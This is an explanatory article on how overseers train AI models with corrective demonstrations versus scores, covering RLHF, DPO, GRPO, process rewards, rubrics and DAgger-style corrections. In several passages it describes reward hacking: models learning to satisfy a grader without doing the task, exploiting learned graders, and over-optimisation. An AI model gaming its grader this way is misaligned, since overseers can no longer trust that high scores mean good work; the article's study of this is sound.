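# Corrective demonstrations and evaluative scores as feedback for overseeing AI

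## What is the difference between correcting an AI's action and grading it?

Developers shape an AI model's behaviour partly by training it on feedback about what it did or should have done. The person or model that gives the feedback is the overseer. An overseer who finds fault with an action can correct it by supplying a better one, or grade it by judging how good it was and leaving the model to find a better one.

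Language models write text one small fragment, or token, at a time, and their training on corrections and grades comes late. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that the resulting model is good at continuing text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Much of the remaining training uses two methods. Supervised fine-tuning makes given target outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives grades, and changes so that well-graded actions become more probable. Roughly speaking, developers use corrections for supervised fine-tuning and grades for reinforcement learning, though many methods mix the two.

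### One wrong sum

Suppose a model has to add 18 and 17. It writes "8 + 7 = 15, so the last digit is 5", then "1 + 1 = 2, so the first digit is 2", and answers 25. *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) uses this sum, without the working, to show the many ways a teacher can respond to the same mistake.

A policy is the model viewed as a rule for picking an action in each situation. An action might be a chess move, a call to a software tool or a piece of text. The state is all the input the policy has when it acts, including its own earlier actions. By the time the model writes its answer, the state contains both the question and the faulty line about 1 + 1.

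The overseer may mark the answer wrong. This is a score, a grade for an action or output, which can be a number, a pass or fail, or a mark on one part. If the model tries the sum twice and answers 25 and 34, the overseer may pick 34 because it is closer. This is a preference label, a judgement of which of two outputs is better. Neither the score nor the preference label includes the correct answer, 35. Overseers cannot grade everything themselves, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that learns from scores or preference labels to predict how the overseer would grade new outputs.

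An overseer can also write 35. If the overseer works the sum without reference to the model's attempt, the result is a demonstration, an example of the right behaviour. If the overseer steps in after the model's first line and writes "1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the first digit is 3", that is a correction, a demonstration that responds to something the model did and starts from the state the model had reached. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) formally treat a demonstration as a sample from an expert policy, independent of anything the learner did, and generally assume that it is the best available behaviour. They define a correction as a change to a particular stretch of the learner's behaviour, which only has to be better than the original. Under this definition, an overseer who changes 25 to 34 has corrected it, even though the right answer is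 35. This is looser than everyday usage, but it is useful because real overseers often improve an answer without fully fixing it.

An edit is a correction that the overseer makes by changing the model's own output, here by replacing the 2 in 25 with a 3. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) records each edit as a context, the model's response and the user's revised version. It measures the edit's size with an edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the response into the revision. Counted in characters, the distance between 25 and 35 is 1. A single edit therefore yields a target (35), a preference (35 over 25) and a kind of score (the smaller the distance, the better the response). If the user changes nothing, the distance is zero.

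Finally, the overseer can write a critique, a written account of what is wrong with an output, such as that the model forgot to carry the ten. A critique need not contain the right answer. Hillier and colleagues cite earlier work by Sumers and colleagues that divides such remarks into evaluative, imperative and descriptive. "That's wrong" is evaluative, and "You should have carried the ten" is imperative. A descriptive remark gives relevant information, for instance that whenever a column adds up to ten or more, the ten moves into the next column. Unlike "wrong" or "35", this rule applies to every sum the model will do.

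### States, targets and weights

However different these responses look on paper, a training procedure has to turn each of them into a change in the model's probabilities. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write several common methods as versions of one objective. Leaving out an optional term that keeps the model from changing too fast, training adjusts the policy π to maximise the average of

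w(s, a) × log π(a | s)

where s is a state, a is an action, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action in that state, and w is a weight. A positive weight makes the action more probable and a negative weight makes it less so. Three choices then define the training signal: whose states go into the average, whose actions serve as the targets, and how much weight each action gets. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, had earlier used a similar scheme, with a data source, a reward function and an algorithm that turns the reward into a weight.

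| Method | Whose states | Whose actions are the targets | Weight on each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations | The overseer's | The overseer's | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's | The model's | How much better the action did than the model usually does from that state; negative if worse |
| Interactive correction | The model's, sometimes mixed with the overseer's | The overseer's | 1 |
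| On-policy distillation | The model's | The model's | How much more probable a teacher model finds the action than the model itself does; negative if less |

Interactive correction uses the same targets and weights as supervised fine-tuning but gets its states from a different source. Li and colleagues' method is a form of interactive correction. It adapts DAgger, an older algorithm in which an expert supplies the right action for states the learner has reached.

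In the sum example, supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each line of the overseer's working, with the same weight of 1 for every line. (When the targets are an expert's actions, researchers also call this behaviour cloning.) Reinforcement learning gives the model's own answer, 25, a negative weight. This moves probability from 25 to the other answers the model might have written, including 35 but also 24 and 34. Interactive correction starts from the model's own first line and raises the probability of "1 + 1 + 1 = 3" as the next line.

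On-policy distillation looks like grading but behaves a little like correction. A teacher model scores each token the student writes by the probability the teacher assigns to it. Suppose the student has written "1 + 1" and gives the continuation "= 2" a probability of 0.8, while the teacher, which would have added the carried ten, gives it 0.01. The weight is then log(0.01/0.8), or about −4.4. It would be zero if the two probabilities were equal. The answer 25 may well receive almost no penalty, because the teacher would also assign it a high probability after the faulty line. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates this with a puzzle in which the wrong final answer is not penalized but the phrases that led to it are.

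"On-policy" training data comes from states that the model reached by its own actions. Such data matters because of covariate shift, the mismatch between the states a model encountered in training and those it reaches when it acts alone. If an overseer always carries the ten, a model trained only on the overseer's demonstrations has no example of what to write just after a missed carry, though it will sometimes miss one. Thinking Machines compares training on such demonstrations to watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but come from positions that a novice rarely reaches.

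Some researchers think the source of the states is more basic than the form of the feedback. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) concludes that post-training is about both the training objective and where in the model's state space the supervision falls. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) sorts methods first by who produced the behaviour and only then by the form of the feedback. But it notes that reinforcement learning and teacher-guided training can use identical model-written attempts and still improve the model through different signals, a scalar grade in the first case and the teacher's own judgement of each step in the second. When an overseer responds to a finished attempt, the states are already fixed, so the overseer can choose only the target and the weight.

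Grades can also produce targets for the model to train on. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues describe a method in which the model answers each question several times, a check identifies the correct answers, and the model trains on those with a weight of 1 and on the rest with a weight of 0. If one attempt in ten gives the correct answer, 35, that attempt in effect becomes a demonstration written by the model itself. If no attempt is correct, the method has nothing to train on for that question.

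### What to do, and how good it was

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts feedback by what the person giving it is trying to do. In its example, the owner of a household robot can evaluate it by saying they didn't like how it cleaned something, instruct it to use a different cleaner, or describe something, such as that wooden surfaces of this kind always need the special cleaner.

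Suppose a model answers 25 when the correct answer is 35. The score "wrong" is true of 25 but would be false of 35, whereas the instruction to write 35 stays the same whatever the model answered. A model that learns only from scores therefore has to try different answers. After "wrong", 89 other two-digit numbers remain, and the model finds out that 35 is correct only by producing it and receiving a pass.

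When a person rewrites a model's email, the rewrite shows what they wanted. But the rewrite alone doesn't show whether the original was unusable or just not to their taste, or whether a third version would have worked just as well. A correction does imply a weak grade, that the new version is better than the old one. A grade implies a correction only in special cases, such as a true-or-false question, where there is only one other possible answer.

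In ordinary use, a single reply often both grades an action and corrects it. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a software agent that it should have checked the file first. The reply indicates that the action was bad and what the agent should have done. The paper's training system separates the grade from the correction. A judge model reads the reply and votes several times on whether the action was good, bad or neutral, and the majority vote becomes the score. The judge also decides whether the reply contains a usable correction and, if so, writes it as a short hint. Many replies, such as "Thanks, looks good", contain only a grade, while an error message that points to a particular line of code can provide both.

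### The whole answer or one step of it

Overseers also differ in how much of the behaviour they respond to at once. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) makes the usual distinction between outcome feedback, which assesses only the final result, and process feedback, which evaluates each step. For the sum, an overseer giving outcome feedback would mark only the final answer, 25, while one giving process feedback would put a tick beside 8 + 7 = 15 and a cross beside 1 + 1 = 2.

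There are degrees in between. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), which treats the matter as an inspection problem, defines partial supervision as labels on every k-th step. When k is 1, practically every step has a label, and when k equals the number of steps, the learner gets only the outcome. Every step remains readable whatever the value of k, but supplying the missing labels may take a human expert or a formal proof. The difference between labeling the steps and labeling only the outcome is small for a two-line sum, but much larger for a coding agent that searches a project, opens files, edits several of them and submits a patch, then receives a single pass or fail from a set of tests.

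Step-by-step marks and corrections help in different ways, though both feel more helpful than a bare "wrong", which makes this distinction easy to confuse with the previous one. The cross beside 1 + 1 = 2 locates the fault but doesn't supply the correct line, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A demonstration of the whole sum supplies that line but doesn't show the model where its own attempt went wrong. An edit to the faulty line both locates the fault and supplies the correct line, which is a large part of its appeal.

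### Why the choice matters for oversight

Training can teach a model what an overseer wants only if the feedback contains that information. Developers commonly fine-tune language models using pairwise comparisons, which Metz, Lindner and colleagues call a very limited way to give feedback. The researchers argue for more expressive kinds, provided that a training procedure can use them.

The choice also determines what the overseer must be able to do. Correcting an action requires knowing how to do the task, while grading it only requires telling a good result from a bad one. For many tasks that is easier. For example, a person who could never have written a program can often see that it crashes. Correction keeps the model close to what an overseer would do, including the overseer's errors. Grading lets the model find any behavior that earns a good grade, so it can learn to outperform its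 overseer, but it can also learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task.

Corrections and grades can be compared on four criteria, and no form of feedback is obviously best on all of them. The first is information, or how much a learner can take from one piece of feedback. The correction "35" gives the learner the answer, while the grade "wrong" does not. The second is resources, which include the overseer's time and skill and the computation needed to use the feedback. The third is overseer error, the mistakes people and models make when they supply feedback. An overseer who also forgets to carry will write 25 as the correction and will accept 25 when grading. The fourth is exploitation, in which the model learns to earn good feedback by some means other than good work. A hurried grader who judges by neat layout will pass a tidy page with the wrong total, and reinforcement learning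 makes whatever passes more common. Taken far enough, this becomes over-optimisation, in which training against an imperfect grader continues past the point where the real quality of the work starts to fall, even though the grades keep rising.

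## How does a model learn from scores and preference labels?

Because overseers can grade only a sample of outputs, developers usually use a reward model to score the rest. Developers sample two or more outputs for each of many prompts, and overseers label them, most often by picking the better of two. The developers then fit the reward model to these labels and train the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

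### From labels to scores

Suppose a user asks why the sea has tides, and an overseer prefers reply A to reply B. The label contains no number, but reinforcement learning needs one. Developers therefore assume that every reply has a hidden score and that overseers tend to prefer the reply with the higher score. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

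P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

where x is the prompt and r(x, A) is the score of reply A to that prompt. The right-hand side equals σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If A scores 1 point more than B, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), so overseers should prefer A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only the gap matters. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself.

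The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For each labelled pair, its training loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the output the overseer preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, and log is the natural logarithm. If the reward model puts A ahead by 1 point and the overseer did prefer A, the loss is 0.31. If the overseer preferred B, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss.

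This relies on some strong assumptions, including two that Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered*: that a numerical reward can express what the user wants, and that a machine learning model can approximate that reward. The formula also implies that overseers almost never err when one output is much better. Christiano and colleagues thought people make some mistakes however easy the choice, so they assumed a 10% chance that the overseer answers at random. This limits the predicted probability that the overseer picks the better output to 95%, however much better it is.

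### Training the policy, with a penalty for drifting

The policy then learns to maximise the average, over prompts and its own outputs, of

r(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to output y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The average of the log term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The number β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy is ten times as likely as the reference to write a reply that scores 2. The penalty is 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23, which lowers the reply's score to 1.77.

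Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may give the same high-scoring answer to every prompt. The penalty also limits over-optimisation but doesn't prevent it.

The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

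where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the ideal policy is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high scores. If two replies start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and 7.4 times as likely when β is 0.5. But computing Z(x) means summing over every possible reply, which is hopeless in practice. Reinforcement learning approaches the same policy by trial and error.

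### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids both the separate reward model and the trial and error. Rearranging the formula for the ideal policy gives the score in terms of probabilities:

r(x, y) = β × log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss, with the policy being trained in place of π*, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

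−log σ( β × log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β × log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Each log term measures how much an output's probability has changed since training began. At the start, both terms are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63 if the preferred output doubles in probability and the rejected one halves. Pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly have the most influence on the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

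In the original DPO paper's tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. DPO can learn from any pair of outputs where one is preferred, including a response and a user's edit of it. But standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so the model gets no feedback on the new outputs it would write as training changes it.

### One grade for many steps

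A passing score on a long answer doesn't show which step earned it. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it. The simplest methods give every token in an output the same weight, which is crude but workable for short answers. However, a hard competition problem can take more than 30,000 tokens, and in one set-up coding agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent makes a wrong tool call at turn 3, then dozens of sound ones, and fails the task, these methods penalize every call equally.

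Early RLHF eased the problem with a value function, a network that predicts the final grade from an unfinished output and so gives each token its own baseline. Many newer systems compare several attempts at the same prompt instead. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, the weight on every token of an attempt is

(R − μ) / s

where R is the attempt's grade, μ is the average grade in the group, and s is the standard deviation of the grades.

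Suppose a model tries 18 + 17 eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Each correct attempt gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and the eight weights add up to zero. If all eight attempts begin with "8 + 7 = 15", the weights' effects on that line cancel out. Training instead changes how the model writes the next line, where some attempts carry the ten and others don't. Repeated attempts therefore provide some credit assignment on their own. This helps less with long tasks, because the attempts soon reach different states and have little in common.

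### When every attempt gets the same grade

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every grade equals the average, so every weight is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with pass-or-fail grades, the size of the GRPO update scales with √(k(G − k)) / G, where G is the number of attempts and k is the number that pass. For eight attempts, this factor is 0.5 when four pass, 0.33 when one passes, and 0 when none or all pass.

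If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous (all correct or all wrong) with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, that is under 1% for a problem it solves half the time but 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick calculate from recorded success rates on about 215,000 maths problems that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Larger groups help, but getting 95% of the signal that an unlimited group would provide takes 11 attempts when the model solves the problem half the time and 69 when it solves it 5% of the time.

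Some developers throw out unanimous groups and sample other problems. This keeps the training signal strong, but the model still learns nothing from problems it always fails, which are the ones it most needs to learn. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-fail problems and model performance across training checkpoints. Some of that correlation arises because a weaker model fails more problems. A unanimous group can still change the model. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that the KL penalty still applies when the grades cancel out, so the update only moves the model back towards the reference model.

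### Finer grades

Grading each step helps with both problems. Eight failed attempts at a sum may still contain different numbers of correct lines, and step labels show which lines are correct. A model that learns to give these labels is called a process reward model. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained reward models on identical sets of maths solutions and varied only the labels, using a large reward model to supply the step labels. Step labels worked better than outcome labels at every amount of data, partly because checking only the final answer accepts solutions that reach it by faulty reasoning.

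Step grades may not be needed in principle. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, learning from outcomes requires more data than learning from step grades by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. It suggests that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. That factor can still be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 100-step task would need 10,000 times as much data.

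Step graders also have practical problems. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, abandoned them early in the project because steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to judge, and because the policy could easily exploit a learned grader. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between outcome checks, which are reliable but sparse, and step grades, which are plentiful but fallible. Because human step labels are reliable but expensive, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a grader to reason through a solution and rewards it only for a correct final verdict, on the theory that it has to judge the steps well to get the verdict right.

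Marks can be finer still, down to single tokens. On-policy distillation marks each token using a teacher model's probabilities. Without a teacher, developers can return to a point in the attempt and let the model finish from there many times. If six of ten continuations reach 35 after the line "8 + 7 = 15", but none do after "1 + 1 = 2", the second line has lowered the estimated chance of success from 0.6 to 0. Zhang shows that this comparison gives an unbiased estimate if each rerun starts from the same state under the same conditions. An agent that has already sent an email or changed a database may not be able to return to an earlier state.

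A rubric divides the grade by quality instead of by position. It is a list of criteria with weights, and a model typically judges whether the output meets each one. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) calculates the reward as

Σ(weight × mark) / Σ(weight)

For the question about tides, a rubric might give 3 points for naming the Moon's gravity, 2 for explaining why most coasts have two high tides a day, and 1 for brevity. A reply that meets the first and last criteria gets 4/6, or 0.67, and one that meets only the first gets 0.5. The rubric therefore ranks the two replies, whereas a strict pass-or-fail check would fail both, and the model would learn nothing from the group. But combining the marks again gives one number for the whole reply, so a rubric by itself does little to show which sentence is at fault.

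### From human comparisons to checkers and rubrics

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, developed their method on simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with a very non-human body. Training can take thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to grade, so they trained a reward model. They chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons of clips one or two seconds long, which people made in under an hour. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

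OpenAI's InstructGPT made it standard to train language models on comparisons after demonstrations. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict web text. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which used some 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs; a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. The reward model correctly predicted the preferences of the contractors whose rankings it was trained on about 72% of the time, roughly as often as the contractors agreed with one another.

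Overseers preferred the fine-tuned model to GPT-3, and they preferred the model trained further on comparisons over both. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of that final model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The final model had learned from both demonstrations and comparisons and had more data, so these results don't show that grading works better than demonstrating. Rafailov and colleagues say that training on comparisons caught on partly because relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

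By 2026 human preferences were one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback, automatic checks and rubrics. Automatic checkers compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model's developers used only such checks for reinforcement learning because every training prompt could be checked this way, and noise from a reward model could have overwhelmed the signal. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a checker as a rubric with a single criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

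DeepSeek's more recent model combines these approaches. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers use checkers and test cases where verification is easy. For other tasks, they have replaced the conventional reward model, which only outputs a number, with the policy itself, which grades outputs using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's grading along with its writing. The developers say this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. *SWE-Critix* (2026) instead trains a separate grader to judge the work of coding agents, with a reward of +1 when its verdict matches the test results and −1 when it doesn't. The training also uses the same penalty for drifting from the starting model.

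Tasks with no objective check still depend on expert judgement. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model to write short stories, using a much stronger model in place of the human expert. Training against a weak model grader achieved 8% of the improvement that came from having the expert grade everything. When they repeatedly fine-tuned the weak grader on the expert's written assessments of new stories, training achieved about 80% of that improvement with as little as a twentieth of the expert grading.

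## How does a model learn from corrections to its own actions?

A correction starts from a state that the model reached itself. Much of the research on why this matters comes from robotics and game playing, where the overseer is usually called an expert. Researchers in these fields found early on that a learner can closely copy an expert's own runs and still perform badly.

### Why copying an expert can fail

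In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a program learned to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart. A person drove laps of a track, and the program learned to predict the person's joystick position from the screen image. Extra laps didn't help because the person drove well, so the laps were much alike and taught the program little about getting back from the edge of the track.

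Much the same happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of every button press. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner sometimes ended up right against one and got stuck, because no demonstration showed what to do from there.

This is covariate shift at work. One mistake takes the learner to a state unlike those in its training data, where it is more likely to make another. Ross and colleagues give a limit on the damage:

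J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the average total cost of a run, π is the learner, π* is the expert, and T is the number of steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is how often the learner disagrees with the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits.

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the error rate is 1%, and each wrong step counts as one error. The limit is then 100² × 0.01, or 100 errors, so the learner could get every step wrong. This can happen because the 1% is an average over the whole run. A learner that always gets the first step wrong, but would get the other 99 right if someone put it back on the expert's path, has an error rate of exactly 1%. If there is no way back from the first mistake, it gets all 100 steps wrong. If the errors are spread evenly over the run and there is still no way back, it gets about 37 steps wrong on average.

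### The DAgger algorithm

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset D.
2. Choose any initial policy for the learner.
3. In each round i, form a mixed policy that uses the expert's action with probability β_i and the learner's action otherwise.
4. Run the mixed policy on the task for T steps, one or more times.
5. For every state visited, record the state and the action the expert would take there.
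6. Add these pairs to D, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
7. Train the next policy to predict the expert's actions on the whole of D, then return to line 3.
8. After N rounds, return whichever policy does best on validation runs.

The expert provides the corrections at line 5 by labeling every state, whether the expert or the learner was in control. In the first round β is usually 1, so the data are ordinary demonstrations. After that β falls, either straight to 0 or gradually, and more of the states come from the learner. As D grows, it comes to cover the situations the learner is likely to get into.

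If the learner has an error rate of ε on the states that it visits itself, the limit becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the extra cost is at most 100 × 0.01 × u, which is simply u. If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 3, the limit is 3, compared with 100 for plain copying. But if a mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u may be as high as 100, and the limit is no better than before.

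The proof starts with a run that the expert controls entirely, then hands the learner the first step, then the first two, and so on until the learner controls all T. Each extension replaces one expert action with one of the learner's. This adds loss only when the two actions differ, which happens with an average probability of ε, and it never adds more than u. Together, the T extensions add at most uTε to the expected loss.

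The comparison slightly favours DAgger because the two limits use different error rates. Being right 99% of the time is harder in the messier states a learner gets into than in the states an expert visits. DAgger's full guarantee also adds a constant and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T. Far fewer rounds were enough in the kart game, where each round added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15.

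In the Mario game, a gradual handover worked slightly better than an abrupt one. When the learner had full control from the second round, the early data contained many near-identical states of Mario stuck in one place. With a gradual handover, the expert's occasional moves freed him and made the data more varied.

DAgger made less difference when Ross and colleagues used it to train a model to read handwritten words one letter at a time, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The model used its previous guess to help read the next letter, but that guess was only a small part of its input, and the rest didn't depend on the model. By contrast, a language-model agent's input soon consists mostly of its own text and the results of its own tool calls.

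### When plain copying is enough

For years, researchers cited the T² in the first limit as a reason to prefer interactive methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that copying can often avoid it. Their learner minimises −log π(a | s) for each of the expert's actions, which is also the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ

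J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where J now stands for average total reward instead of cost, R is the most reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the run doesn't appear. If a task pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, R is 1 whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand.

The argument is based on whole runs instead of single steps. The learner loses reward only if it disagrees with the expert at some point, and then it loses at most R. Up to the first disagreement, a run controlled by the learner is identical to one controlled by the expert, so the chance of a disagreement is the same in both. Fitting the demonstrations well limits that chance directly, so the calculation doesn't need to account for covariate shift.

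The guarantee has conditions that the kart experiment probably didn't meet. The learner must be able to represent the expert exactly, and a linear controller that sees a 25 × 19 pixel image probably can't represent a human driver that well. The term |Π| must also not grow too much as runs get longer. That is a reasonable assumption when one network chooses every action, as in a language model, but not when each step has its own policy. If the expert's choices vary at random and every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the run's length, and interactive correction can't avoid this in the worst case.

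Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training a fresh copy of an expert's network on the expert's runs. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy did about as well on long runs as on short ones. On a task of closing nested brackets, it did worse on longer strings, apparently because these require a more complex expert.

When the guarantee's conditions hold, no interactive method can beat copying on every problem. But corrections can help for reasons unrelated to length. In one example by Foster and colleagues, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate and its second is easy. A learner that only copies has to master the first move, while one that gets corrections can get it wrong and learn how to recover. In another example, the expert also reveals how good each available action would have been. The learner then needs only a few runs. It needs many if it gets corrections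 without these grades, or if the grades are given on the expert's runs instead of its own. Foster and colleagues call such constructions somewhat contrived, but this one shows that a learner given both corrections and grades can need fewer runs than a learner given only one of them.

Robots are harder than language models to train by copying an expert, because their actions are continuous. A language model picks from a fixed list of tokens and can match the expert's choice exactly, but a copied arm movement is always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the resulting errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen to simple policies even when the physical system damps out disturbances. Policies that commit to several movements at a time did much better in the paper's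 simulations, which may help explain why they are popular in robotics. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can rule out exponential errors.

### Letting the overseer decide when to step in

DAgger needs an expert who will label every state. A planning program can do that, but a person would have to keep showing how they would steer while the car follows the policy's steering instead. *HG-DAgger* (2018), short for "human-gated DAgger", lets the person watch and take control only when the policy drives poorly. The policy then trains on the actions the person takes before handing control back. This is much more natural for the person, but it loses some of DAgger's coverage because states where the person doesn't intervene get no label.

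A robot can also ask for help, typically when several versions of its policy disagree about what to do next, so the person doesn't have to watch all the time. But *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that these schemes depend on how accurate the robot's estimates are, and a robot that is confidently wrong won't ask. *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the person's input with the policy's own action, so the person can nudge the robot without taking over.

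A learner can infer more from an intervention than which action to take. Suppose a robot reaches for a cup, and a person takes over at step 41. The takeover suggests that things were going wrong just before step 41 and that most of the earlier steps were acceptable. When the person returns control, that suggests the robot can manage from there. The timing of interventions therefore works as a rough score for the actions nobody corrected.

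HG-DAgger discards the uncorrected steps, but several later methods use them. Intervention Weighted Regression trains on them too, but gives the corrections extra weight so that the much larger number of uncorrected steps doesn't outweigh them. Sirius uses the history of interventions to estimate how far to trust each piece of data. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a model on the person's decisions to intervene and uses it to decide when the robot should ask for help, which happens less often as the robot improves. These methods all rely on the person stepping in when they should. Someone who doesn't intervene may be satisfied, but they may also be distracted or not know how to fix the problem.

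### Corrections and scores on robots

In *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022) compared corrections with scores. Twelve people trained a simulated robot arm on four tasks. Every method started from the same 10 demonstrations and continued for 100 attempts, which took around 20 minutes. With scores only, the person pressed a button to mark stretches of behaviour as good or bad, and the arm trained on the good ones. With corrections, the person steered the arm with a gamepad. The table shows how often the trained arm succeeded.

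| Task | 10 demonstrations only | Scores only | Corrections only (HG-DAgger) | Corrections plus all uncorrected steps | Corrections and scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a microwave | 78% | 81% | 74% | 88% | 92% |
| Push a button | 25% | 41% | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| Take the lid off a saucepan | 28% | 42% | 71% | 80% | 91% |
| Unplug a charger | 20% | 32% | 66% | 81% | 90% |

Corrections alone worked better than scores alone on every task except closing the microwave, which the arm could already do most of the time. Using both worked best on every task. It also beat a policy trained on 100 perfect demonstrations, although people had to correct only 14% to 21% of the steps.

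Like the other training methods, the combined method maximises q × log π(a | s), where q is the weight given to each step. The weight is 1 for steps that the person left alone and 0 for steps marked as bad. For corrected steps, it is the number of uncorrected steps divided by the number of corrected ones. If the person corrected one step in five, each correction counts four times as much as a step left alone.

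Every participant said that being able to mark behaviour as bad helped when they couldn't correct the robot effectively. Sometimes no correction is possible, for example after the arm has knocked an object off the table. The less skilled participants gained the most from this option.

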